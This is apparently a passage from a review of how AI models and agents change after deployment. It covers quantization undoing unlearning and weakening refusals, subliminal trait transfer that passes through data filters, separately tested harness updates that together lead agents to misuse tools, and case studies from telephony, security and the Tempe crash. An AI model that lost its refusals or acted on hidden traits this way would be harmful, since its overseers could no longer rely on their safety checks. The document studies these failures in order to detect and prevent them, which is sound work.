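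Later researchers have sought more efficient ways to make the changes large enough. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freeze the original weights and concentrate the unlearning in a small set of added weights. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) edits selected layers and measures the share of edits that are at least half a rounding step. In a small Llama model, a larger share reached that size than when the edits were spread across the whole network.

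*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports low scores for word-for-word recall after 4-bit quantization, 5.79 for the news articles and 0.87 for the books. On questions about the articles' content, the score rose by 9.43 points to 28.80. This increase may be less worrying than it seems, because the 4-bit model that Zhang and colleagues had retrained without the articles scored 36.0 on the same kind of test. On questions about the books, the score fell by 5.42 points.

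These methods have not eliminated the problem. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that after unlearning, models retained on average about 13% of the news knowledge at full precision but about 54% at 4 bits. A developer who claims that a model has forgotten something therefore needs to specify at what precision this is true.

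### Bias and refusals after compression

Unlearning may be especially fragile because it makes such small changes. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested a more ordinary behaviour, answering "unknown" when a question cannot be answered. They used 12,148 questions from BBQ, a bias benchmark. A typical question describes two people who differ in, for example, age or religion, and asks which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is always "unknown", and one of the wrong answers matches a stereotype.

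The researchers asked three models each question five times at each of five levels of precision, which produced 911,100 answers. They called a question unbiased if the full-precision model never chose the stereotype in five attempts. The table shows the share of these questions that received at least one stereotyped answer after quantization. It also shows the increase in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

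| Model | Newly biased, 8 bits | Newly biased, 4 bits | Newly biased, 3 bits | Perplexity, 4 bits | Perplexity, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | +10.5% | +83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | +2.8% | +10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | +4.0% | +27.5% |

The paper's averages imply that the newly biased questions received stereotyped answers about 90% of the time at 3 bits, far more than the one in five that could be a fluke. Chance also cannot easily explain why the share is so much higher at 3 bits than at 8.

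Some questions changed in the opposite direction. On questions where the full-precision models had always chosen the stereotype, the 3-bit versions chose it only about 71% of the time. The overall share of stereotyped answers still rose, from 17.5% to 24.2%, because far more questions had started out unbiased. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that quantization weakens what the models learned in instruction tuning, so that they fall back on stereotypes from their original training data. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test versions of the models from before instruction tuning. Their results would also fit a simpler explanation, that rounding disturbs all learned answers and most of those answers were unbiased to begin with.

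According to the abstract, perplexity rose by under 3% at 4 bits in all three models, but the paper's table shows increases of 2.8% to 10.5%. At 3 bits, an increase of 83% would alarm most developers, so perplexity did reveal the damage in some cases. But it was a poor guide to how much bias to expect. Qwen's perplexity rose more than Mistral's at both 4 and 3 bits, yet Qwen developed much less new bias.

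In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) asked whether a developer could skip safety tests if a compressed model still wrote well. He compared 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with at most about 7 billion parameters each. He tested each combination on 735 quality prompts, such as requests for summaries and code, and 468 safety prompts, including harmful requests.

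He called a combination a "hidden danger" if its rate of refusing harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points while its quality rose or fell by no more than 2 points. Nine combinations met this definition. The most extreme was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in the GPTQ format, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points while its refusal rate fell by 68 points.

The next table compares the formats. The digit in names like Q4_K_M gives the approximate number of bits per weight, and AWQ and GPTQ also used 4 bits. The last column shows the largest change in refusals for any model, based on another language model's judgments of the answers.

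| Format | Models tested | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Models compressed to the first four formats refused almost as before, though one Q4_K_M model failed Kadadekar's wider set of safety checks. Q4_K_M differs from the last two formats in this respect, so the label "4-bit" is a poor guide to whether a model will still refuse.

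Part of this contrast may come from differences in software rather than from rounding. Kadadekar ran the Q formats in different software from AWQ and GPTQ, and a change in how the software presented the prompts could affect both scores. It is also odd for a model's writing to improve by eight points when its weights become less precise. But the loss of refusals would matter to a company deciding whether to release the compressed model, whatever the cause.

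A second language model relabelled 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the first model's on 89.9% of them and did not change which combinations counted as dangerous. No humans checked the answers, and larger models may behave differently.

### Why quality scores missed the change

Both studies compared a test of ordinary ability with a test of a particular behaviour, and the first kind of test is unlikely to detect changes in that behaviour. For example, if 10 of the 1,000 prompts in a company's test are harmful requests, a model that goes from refusing all 10 to refusing 4 loses only 0.6 percentage points. The quality prompts in Kadadekar's study were summaries, code and similar tasks, so a model could stop refusing harmful requests without losing any quality points.

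Gains can also hide losses in an average score, as Xu and Wu found with GPT models. Rath and Maliakkal cite an earlier study in which quantization reduced accuracy by less than 2% but changed 5% to 16% of the answers. A tester has to compare the original and quantized models question by question to notice this.

The tests also measure something close to what the compression methods are designed to preserve. AWQ and GPTQ choose how to round weights partly by using general texts, often from sources like Wikipedia, and keeping the model's behaviour on them close to the original. A perplexity test on similar texts therefore mostly confirms that the rounding preserved that behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues applied AWQ and GPTQ to unlearned models, about as much of the news knowledge came back as with simple rounding. They suggest this happened because the general texts did not match the material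 to be forgotten.

Looking inside the model may not reveal the problem either. Researchers can identify a direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with refusing. Kadadekar found that this direction was nearly the same in every AWQ and GPTQ model as in the original, with a similarity above 0.97 out of 1, even where refusals had fallen sharply. The wording of the refusals was a better warning sign, because models that refused less also tended to begin their refusals in more varied ways. A score based on this and related signs flagged all ten combinations that were dangerous or nearly so, while clearing 23 of the 45 compressed versions. But Kadadekar chose the score's threshold using the same data, so it may do less well on new data.

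### Pruning before or after quantizing

A developer who wants a very small model may both prune and quantize it. The order can matter, as it does when rounding and multiplying a number. Suppose two weights are 1.2 and 1.4, pruning deletes the smaller one, and quantization rounds to whole numbers. If the developer prunes first, the 1.2 is deleted and the 1.4 then becomes 1. If the developer quantizes first, both weights become 1, and pruning may then delete the one that was originally 1.4.

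Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune*, propose that developers apply the gentler method first and the harsher one last. They measure harshness by how much each method damages the model when used alone. They argue that the best order depends on the settings, whereas earlier theoretical work had concluded that pruning should always come first.

They tested this on Llama models with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters, pruning 5% to 30% of the weights and quantizing to between 4 and 8 bits. As they had predicted, quantizing first became more favourable as quantization became gentler relative to pruning. In one comparison with only 5% pruning, the order changed perplexity by 0.001 at 8 bits. At 4 bits, where quantization was much harsher than pruning, quantizing first made perplexity 49.9 points worse than pruning first.

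The order of pruning and quantization sometimes made no difference. The pruning method SLEB removes whole blocks of the network instead of individual weights. At 6 bits or more, it removed the same blocks whether or not the model had already been quantized, so both orders produced the same result. At 4 bits it removed different blocks, and quantizing first made perplexity 9.4 points worse.

The same study found a conflict between pruning and rotation, a step some quantization methods use to mix the weights together so that no single value is extreme and rounding does less harm. Pruning a rotated Llama model raised its perplexity much more than pruning an unrotated one, because the mixing changed which weights looked unimportant.

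Choosing the better order often improved language models only slightly, but it helped image classifiers more. The researchers measured perplexity and accuracy but not bias or refusals. Quality scores predicted refusals badly in Kadadekar's study, so a developer cannot assume that the order with lower perplexity is also safer.

### A trait that passes through a filter

Distillation changes a model's weights by training it on another model's output. A developer worried about what the model being trained might learn can filter that output first. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that a trait can pass from one model to the other even when the filter removes every visible reference to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

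Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed much the same procedure. They told a teacher model that it loved cats, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without telling it that it loved cats, and asked it to name its favourite animal. In some settings, the student became much more likely to choose cats.

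The filter worked as specified, since no word about cats reached the student. But the teacher's instructions had slightly changed which numbers it generated, and the student learned to reproduce that change.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. The model with two weights shows why this might matter. Suppose a student starts with *a* = 5 and *b* = 5, and its teacher is a copy in which *a* has risen to 7. A fondness for cats depends on *a*, while the numbers a model writes depend on *a* + *b*. The student trains on the teacher's numbers until its own sum is also 12, which leaves it with *a* = 6 and *b* = 6. Its *a* has moved halfway to the teacher's, although it trained only on numbers. In a student with a different base model, a fondness for cats might depend on some other weight, and learning to write the same numbers need not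 change that weight.

Later experiments confirmed the effect, but it appeared only under some conditions. Nief and colleagues observed it in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the fine-tuning method. LoRA, a popular method that takes less computation than training all the weights, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the addition's capacity. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

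How strongly a trait showed also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. In one test, a student model trained on numbers produced by a teacher model that favored wolves, with a system prompt telling the student that it was ChatGPT. With the same prompt at test time, 97.9% of the student's answers about animals contained "wolf". With Qwen's usual prompt, the figure was 0.9%, and with an empty prompt it was 13.0%, not far above the 8.9% of a model without the training. These figures are approximate, because the researchers counted the letters "wolf", which also appear in other words. A developer who tested the student only with an empty prompt could easily miss a trait that dominates its answers under the finished product's prompt.

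The effect matters in practice because many developers use LoRA, although the word "artifact" in the paper's title may suggest that they can ignore it. Cloud and colleagues also found strong and consistent effects in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not publish how that service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same explanation applies. Most of Nief and colleagues' experiments concerned favourite animals, which leaves open whether more serious traits depend on context in the same way.

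A better filter may require access to the models as well as the data. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) eliminated the effect by removing from the training data the digits on which the teacher and the student would have made different predictions. A developer has to run both models to find those digits, so one who bought the numbers from another company and had no access to the teacher could not use this method.

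## Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

Developers can also change how an AI agent behaves without changing the model's weights, by editing its agent harness. This is the software that gives a language model its memory, prompts, tools and skills (reusable written procedures). Some agents now edit their own harnesses. After a task, the agent might save a lesson to its memory, reword its instructions or build a new tool, and it keeps the change for later tasks.

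Each change can be tested before the agent keeps it. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether changes that pass such tests separately can be unsafe together. This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied unlearning.

### Comparing four versions

In their introductory example, an agent follows the rule that anyone in an authorised group may use any bank account on a list. An update to the prompt adds Bob to the group, and an update to the memory adds an account called BoA to the list. Bob can use BoA only after both updates, because he must be in the group and the account must be on the list.

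Suppose the group had three members and the list had two accounts before the updates. The table shows the number of permissions, with one for each pairing of a person and an account.

| Version | People | Accounts | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither update | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Bob added | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| BoA added | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Both updates | 4 | 3 | 12 |

There are six permissions to start with. Adding Bob alone creates two more and adding BoA alone creates three, so someone who had tested the updates separately might expect 6 + 2 + 3 = 11 after both. There are 12, because Bob also gets permission to use BoA. The earlier formula for the size of an interaction gives 12 − 8 − 9 + 6 = 1.

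A tester needs all four versions. Without the original, she might blame the updates for a fault the agent already had. She also needs the versions with one update each to tell an interaction between the updates from an update that is dangerous by itself.

The twelfth permission is a failure only if the company never meant Bob to use BoA, and nobody wrote down such a restriction. Anyone who read the rule and both updates could have predicted the permission. The example therefore supports "cannot predict" only in its weakest sense, that no single component's specification describes the behaviour.

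A careful developer might catch this failure without planning a four-way comparison. If she adds Bob in March and tests the BoA update in June on the current agent, she is testing both updates together. The failure can still go unnoticed if two teams test their updates on the same old version, or if no request in the June test comes from Bob. Zhang and colleagues emphasise this last problem, that two updates can be in the same harness throughout a test and cause trouble only when a later task uses both.

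### The harness experiments

The bank example is only an illustration. For the experiments, Zhang and colleagues built an agent from components of existing research projects. One project's method updated the memory, and others updated the prompts, skills and tools. The language model was always Qwen3-32B. The researchers did not design any updates to cause harm or hide malicious instructions in the tasks.

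In each comparison, the researchers took one request and two updates to different components, and ran the agent with neither update, with each alone and with both. A comparison was eligible if the agent was safe in the first three versions and still did the task properly with each update alone. An eligible comparison counted as a compositional failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates. They also inspected records of the agent's actions, such as its tool use, for evidence that the combination caused the violation.

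They used three benchmarks that provide simulated tools and criteria for unsafe behaviour. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Benchmark | Comparisons | Eligible | Failures | Share of eligible | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% | 3.7% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% | 1.4% |

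The failure rates among eligible comparisons differ by a factor of twelve, but much of the difference comes from how many comparisons were eligible. Agent-SafetyBench has the highest rate among eligible comparisons and the lowest among all comparisons. The last column shows how strongly the eligibility rule affects the percentages, but it isn't a better failure rate, because ineligible comparisons could not count as failures.

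The researchers also built the three sets of comparisons differently. For AgentDojo, they wrote 60 versions of a request to calculate a refund in a simulated bank. They paired one tool update with each of ten other updates, one to memory and nine to prompts. The 14.0% therefore comes from ten pairs that share a tool update, tested on one type of request. Zhang and colleagues do not say how the 22 failures were divided among the pairs, so a single pair could have caused all of them.

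Agent Security Bench covers much more varied work, with agents for ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. The researchers used 47 ordinary tasks and gave each agent one extra tool that could have serious consequences, such as a tool for shutting down a system. They left out four tasks whose wording might have authorised the agent to use the extra tool. They then tested 235 packages of updates and discarded 61, some because the agent used the extra tool after a single update. This screening helps explain why 91% of the later comparisons were eligible, compared with 26% for AgentDojo and 6% for Agent-SafetyBench.

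The 18.2% for Agent-SafetyBench is based on only two failures in 11 comparisons, and its exact 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3% to 51.8%. The interval includes AgentDojo's 14.0%, so these results do not show that failures are more common on Agent-SafetyBench. The interval may also be too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, and some share updates or tasks.

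### Interaction or chance

A language model can respond differently to the same request each time. Zhang and colleagues do not report repeating any of their runs, and they don't give the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Chance differences between runs can look the same as an interaction between updates.

Suppose an agent misuses a tool in 10% of runs, whatever else is in its harness. In 90% of comparisons, the agent behaves well in the version that adds only the tool, so the comparison is eligible if nothing else goes wrong. In 10% of these eligible comparisons, the agent misuses the tool in the version with both updates. The researchers would record a compositional failure rate of 10%, even though the updates do not interact.

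By the same reasoning, a tool that the agent misuses in 14% of runs could produce AgentDojo's result. Inspecting the agent's actions makes this explanation less likely, since it may show that both updates affected a particular run. But it can't show that the agent would behave well in a rerun with only one of them.

The researchers could do a partial check with the runs they already have. In the example, the agent is unsafe with the tool alone but safe with both updates in 9% of comparisons, and safe with the tool alone but unsafe with both in another 9%. If the real data contained far more of the second kind than the first, chance would be a poor explanation. The paper does not report these numbers. Repeating each run would be a better test. Xu and Wu asked GPT models each question 50 times, which let them distinguish real declines from chance.

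### Three updates at once

Zhang and colleagues also looked for failures that need three updates. They compared eight versions of the agent and counted a failure only if the version with all three updates was unsafe and the other seven were safe.

For example, suppose people in the authorised group can only look at account balances, and the company doesn't mind Bob seeing BoA's balance. A third update adds a tool for making payments. Without the BoA update, Bob can pay only from the two old accounts, which the company allows. Without the update that adds Bob, only the three original members can pay from BoA. Bob can spend BoA's money only if all three updates are present, so testing every pair of updates would not reveal the problem.

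The researchers found 15 such failures in 138 eligible triples on AgentDojo (10.9%) and 3 in 578 on Agent Security Bench (0.5%). On Agent-SafetyBench, only 9 of 637 triples were eligible, which they considered too few to analyse. The AgentDojo triples came from the same small pool of updates as the pairs, so they don't independently confirm the pair results. Chance could produce these failures, just as it could with pairs. If the failures are real, developers can't rely on testing pairs, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly.

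### What the experiments can establish

If repeated runs confirmed even one of the 43 failures with two updates, that failure would be a real example of separately safe updates being unsafe together in a working agent, which Neumann and Singh say separate tests miss. The collapse that VeXact prevented is already an example of such behaviour, but it happened while a model was being trained. The harness experiments are closer to the products that Neumann and Singh have in mind.

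The percentages are much weaker evidence of how often a company should expect such failures. Zhang and colleagues state that they did not try to estimate this for any deployed system. They assembled the agent, chose tasks on which the updates could interact, and in one benchmark chose which tool to add. A different model might use an unnecessary tool less often or more often, and an experiment with one model can't show which.

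The study also can't show whether combining updates makes agents less safe overall. One update might make another safer, for instance if a new instruction stops the agent from misusing a new tool. But the study excludes the comparison if the tool is unsafe by itself, so the count leaves out this kind of benefit.

### The same problem in telephone networks

Telephone engineers have struggled with similar failures for decades. In their field, a feature is an optional function such as call forwarding, and a feature interaction occurs when one feature changes how another behaves. *Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) explains that developers usually build and test features in isolation. Developers of an AI agent may do the same with updates.

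In one of their examples, Alice has blocked calls from her own phone to Carol, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol when he is busy. Alice calls Bob while he is on the phone. If the network forwards the call, Alice reaches Carol despite the block. If it doesn't, Bob's forwarding fails. Each feature works alone, but the network can't satisfy both specifications for this call.

This differs from the bank example, in which the agent obeys every written rule but violates a wish that nobody wrote down. Telephone networks have that problem too. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, describes someone who forwards his calls to a colleague, who forwards hers to a third person, which raises the question of whether a call to the first person should reach the third.

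Suppose Alice is on holiday and has forwarded her calls to Bob, her secretary, who is working at Carol's desk and has forwarded his calls there. A call to Alice should go to Carol's phone, because Bob will answer it. Suppose instead that Bob is on holiday and has forwarded his calls to Carol, his secretary, while Alice is using his office and has forwarded her calls there. A call to Alice should then stop at Bob's phone, because Alice will answer it. The forwarding settings are identical in both cases, so an engineer can't work out the right behaviour without also knowing what the people want.

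Zave also stresses that some interactions are useful. If Bob's directory lists Alice's number, his phone can combine the directory with caller identification to display her name when she calls. Developers who prevented all interactions would lose this feature.

Even after years of research, engineers struggled to say which interactions matter in practice. According to the position paper *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, researchers knew too little about the kinds that occur in real systems.

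### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Ordinary software components can also fail to fit together because their developers made different assumptions. Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) drew this lesson in *Architectural mismatch* from their attempt to build a system out of existing parts, including a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces and two mechanisms for communication between programs. The parts worked but did not fit together, according to *Another motivation*, a lecture slide on the project.

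Garlan and colleagues blamed implicit assumptions about the environment in which each part would run. For example, a developer might assume that her component controls what happens next. Two components built on this assumption may work when tested separately but compete for control when combined in one program. Other assumptions concern the format of data or which other components will be present.

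Tursio's old prompts relied on GPT-4-32k to fill their gaps, so they had a mismatch of this kind with newer models. In a later article, Garlan and colleagues wrote that software had changed dramatically but that mismatch remained an important concern.

### Two secure machines that leak a secret

Components can fail in combination even when their specifications are exact. Computer-security researchers found that two machines can each satisfy a precise mathematical definition of confidentiality and still violate it when connected.

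Noninterference comes from work on computers that handle both secret and public information. A system has this property if removing all the secret inputs would leave its public outputs unchanged. The definition is meant for systems whose inputs completely determine their outputs. For systems that behave partly at random, researchers used a related definition, deducibility security, which requires that nothing a public observer sees can rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

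McCullough's *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) examined what happens to security properties when systems are connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, explains the problem using an example of two machines that count messages.

Machine A receives secret messages and sends secret messages of its own at unpredictable times. Eventually it stops and displays a public word, which is "odd" if it received and sent an odd total number of secret messages, and "even" otherwise. The word reveals nothing about the messages A received, because if it is "odd", for example, A may have received one message and sent none, or received none and sent one. Machine B works the same way, except that it stops when it receives a signal from A. Each machine is secure by itself.

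When A and B are connected, each sends its secret messages to the other. If A sends three messages and B sends two, each counts five messages sent or received, so both display "odd". But if someone outside also sends A one secret message, A counts six and displays "even", while B still displays "odd". Anyone who sees both words can tell that at least one secret message came from outside.

A little algebra shows why. Let *r* be the number of messages that pass between the machines, and let *x* and *y* be the numbers that A and B receive from outside. A displays whether *x* + *r* is odd, and B displays whether *y* + *r* is odd. An observer who doesn't know *r* can't learn anything about *x* from A's word alone. But the difference between the two counts is

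(*x* + *r*) − (*y* + *r*) = *x* − *y*

The unknown *r* cancels, so if one word is "odd" and the other is "even", then *x* − *y* must be odd, and *x* and *y* can't both be zero. Each machine's own messages hid what it had received until both machines counted the same messages.

The machines send messages to each other, so each one's output can affect its own later input. *Multilevel Security*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, attributes most low-level problems of combining secure components to this kind of feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that combining systems without feedback preserves noninterference, and described a way to combine systems with feedback that also preserves it. But Anderson warns that feedback is everywhere in real systems.

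Another solution is to require each machine to have a stronger property, which Brackin and colleagues call restrictiveness. Among other things, a restrictive machine must respond to a public input in the same way whether or not a secret input came just before it. Machine B does not meet this requirement. If a secret message arrives just before the signal to stop, it changes B's count, and B has no time to send another message that would hide the change. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes restrictiveness as a property that a system keeps when all its components have it.

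A similar rule would solve the problem with the bank accounts. The company could let people join the group only if it would trust them with every account, including any added later. It could then approve new members and new accounts separately without creating an unwanted permission. But Bob could no longer join, even though the company was happy for him to use the two old accounts.

### What is new about AI

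The bank example would work equally well with an ordinary access-control program. The general problem is old, since different developers built telephone features and software parts and tested them separately. AI mainly makes the specifications vaguer, which makes the old remedies harder to use.

A telephone engineer can state exactly when a call should be forwarded. Calder and colleagues review many methods, some automatic, that use such descriptions to look for conflicts. Likewise, a mathematician can prove that a counting machine is restrictive, because the machine's definition covers everything it can do. Nobody can state as precisely when a sentence in a prompt will lead Qwen3-32B to use a tool. A developer can write "never use this tool without permission", but that instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will comply.

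An agent's components can also affect one another without anyone deliberately connecting them. Instructions, memories and tool descriptions are typically combined as text in the model's input. A note in memory about how a customer prefers to receive refunds might therefore change how the agent uses a payment tool that a different team added months later. Engineers can try to limit this by restricting what each tool can do, regardless of the model's output.

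Self-editing adds another difficulty because the agent can create new combinations while people are using it. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that the same content can be harmless in one conversation, unsafe as a lasting memory and critical as part of a rule or tool. For example, a manager might tell an agent to let Bob use all the accounts for one afternoon. If the agent saves this as a general lesson about Bob, he may still have access when somebody adds BoA the next month. The manager's instruction was safe when she gave it, and a test of the BoA update would reveal the problem only if it included Bob.

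These examples are all accidents, but an attacker may also choose a harmful combination deliberately. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) notes that many real attacks are compositional.

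## Who can see which stage, and three failures in deployed systems

A developer who owns every part of an agent can test two updates by running the agent with neither, with each alone, and with both, but one who buys parts from other companies may not know that a supplier has updated anything and may be unable to undo the effects. Hopkins and colleagues call these two difficulties hidden interactions and dispersed control, and define them separately on a graph with an arrow from each component to whatever depends on it.

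### Two definitions on one small graph

Suppose five organisations each own one component in a medical scribe's supply chain. The makers of a transcriber and of a language model both trained their products on the same archive of typed-up consultations. The scribe uses both products, and a hospital's record system stores its notes. The graph has two paths:

archive → transcriber → scribe → record system

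archive → language model → scribe → record system

Suppose also that each owner knows about the components up to *m* links upstream and the arrows between them. Interactions further upstream are hidden interactions for that owner. With *m* = 1, the scribe's developer knows about the transcriber and the language model, but not about the archive, which is two links away. The hospital would need *m* = 3 to know about the archive.

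This matters if the developer counts on the language model to correct the transcriber. In her tests, the transcriber gets 5% of drug names wrong, and the language model's supplier reports that it corrects 90% of such errors. She therefore expects 0.5% of the names in the notes to be wrong (0.05 × 0.1). But if the archive's typists regularly confused certain drugs, both products may have learned the same confusions. If the language model corrects none of the transcriber's errors, 5% of the names will be wrong. She could discover the higher error rate by testing the two products together, but she would still not know its cause.

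The formal definition covers interactions "between ancestors further than *m* hops away", where an ancestor is any upstream component. A strict reading excludes the paper's own example, where the unknown arrow ends at a dataset only one link upstream of the owner who can't see that arrow. It makes more sense to count any arrow that starts beyond the owner's view.

Let *h*ᵥ be the way component *v* uses its inputs. Hopkins and colleagues say that *m*-dispersed control exists at *v* if somebody could change the components within *m* links upstream so that *v*'s owner couldn't restore its old behaviour with any new version of *h*ᵥ.

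Suppose the transcriber starts writing doses in micrograms instead of milligrams. The scribe's developer can divide by 1,000 and get the old notes back. But if the transcriber starts rounding doses to whole milligrams, 1 mg and 1.25 mg both become 1 mg, and she can't recover the difference from the transcript. In general, she can't reverse a change that makes two inputs identical if her product used to treat them differently, unless she has another source of the information, such as the original recording.

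Almost every product that depends on a supplier satisfies this definition, because the supplier could always start sending blank pages. A more useful question is whether an owner could reverse a particular change that a supplier is likely to make. The definition also keeps the suppliers fixed, but a developer may be able to switch to a competitor's transcriber.

Knowing the cause of an error is neither necessary nor sufficient for fixing it. A developer who has never heard of the archive can still correct a regular misspelling with a find-and-replace rule, but a developer who reads an announcement that the transcriber will round doses knows exactly what is wrong and still can't fix it.

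### What developers know about their suppliers

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues write in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) that AI supply chains often grow with little documentation or disclosure of who depends on whom. Using existing datasets and information about companies' products, they sorted the participants into roles, such as data providers and companies that deal with the public. In their account, users often see little of what happens upstream, although large business customers can influence their suppliers. They also point out that an application built around one model's peculiarities can be expensive to move to another. A developer who is free to change suppliers may therefore be unable to afford the switch.

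In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to draw the graph of organisations from public documents. Starting with 36 major model providers, their software searched Google for news articles, press releases and company blogs, and a language model extracted the relationships these described. They identified about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 documents. More than half appear in fewer than three entries, so there is little evidence about most of the network.

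Such a map can help an auditor follow what Neumann and Singh call the stakeholder cascade, the people and organisations behind the components. But it leaves out private deals, and it covers the large model providers best. A link between two companies also may not show which model or dataset one supplied to the other. The archive in the scribe example could easily be missing from the map.

Neither study asked developers what they know. If a link is missing from a public map, the developer may be unaware of it or may not have published it, and only interviews or internal records could show which. Requiring documentation might reveal more links, but a supplier can disclose only those it knows about.

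### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 driven by an experimental system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

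The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", predicted where the object would go, and planned the car's movements. The prediction depended on the object's earlier positions and on a typical goal for its class. For example, the system expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along it. It treated "other" objects as stationary. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions.

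The table shows how the system classified the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
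| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Suppose the system locates someone 4 metres from the car's lane, then 3, then 2. Together, these positions show that she is walking towards the lane. But if the system classifies her differently each time, it loses the earlier positions and can't tell from the latest one alone that she is moving.

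At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and preventing a collision would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. The system was designed to suppress braking for one second in such emergencies, while it checked the hazard or the employee took over. Uber had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. When the second ended, the permitted braking still could not prevent a collision, so the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

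The delay was only part of the problem. The system could increase its deceleration by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within this limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. The system had detected the woman more than four seconds before that point, so it would have had much more time to brake if it had recognised where she was going.

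The NTSB found that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its force. The agency also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, among other factors.

The system reported no sensor or software failures, and the prediction and braking software did what Uber had designed it to do. The classifier never identified the woman as a pedestrian. That was a shortcoming in a single component, but the design of the next stage made the consequences worse. If the classification had stayed at "pedestrian", the prediction software could have used the woman's movement to predict that she would cross. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it might have coped with the changing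 classifications.

Uber later ran a simulation in which newer software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash. But the company had changed the classification, prediction and braking rules by then, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The two companies' braking systems also interacted. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but the engineers foresaw a conflict and had it switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, which removed a backup. Both companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for deciding which system's command to follow. Like call blocking and call forwarding, each worked alone but not with the other.

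Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a standard XC90 with a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on a priority rule so both systems could operate together.

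Uber owned the classification, prediction and braking rules, so no supplier was hiding the problem from it. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained employees to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. The drives still didn't reveal the danger in time, perhaps because an attentive employee normally takes over before anyone can see what the system would have done.

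The NTSB relied on Uber for the record of classifications, but investigators could check the car's movements against Volvo's separate recorders. The evidence therefore depends less on one company than it does in the next two cases.

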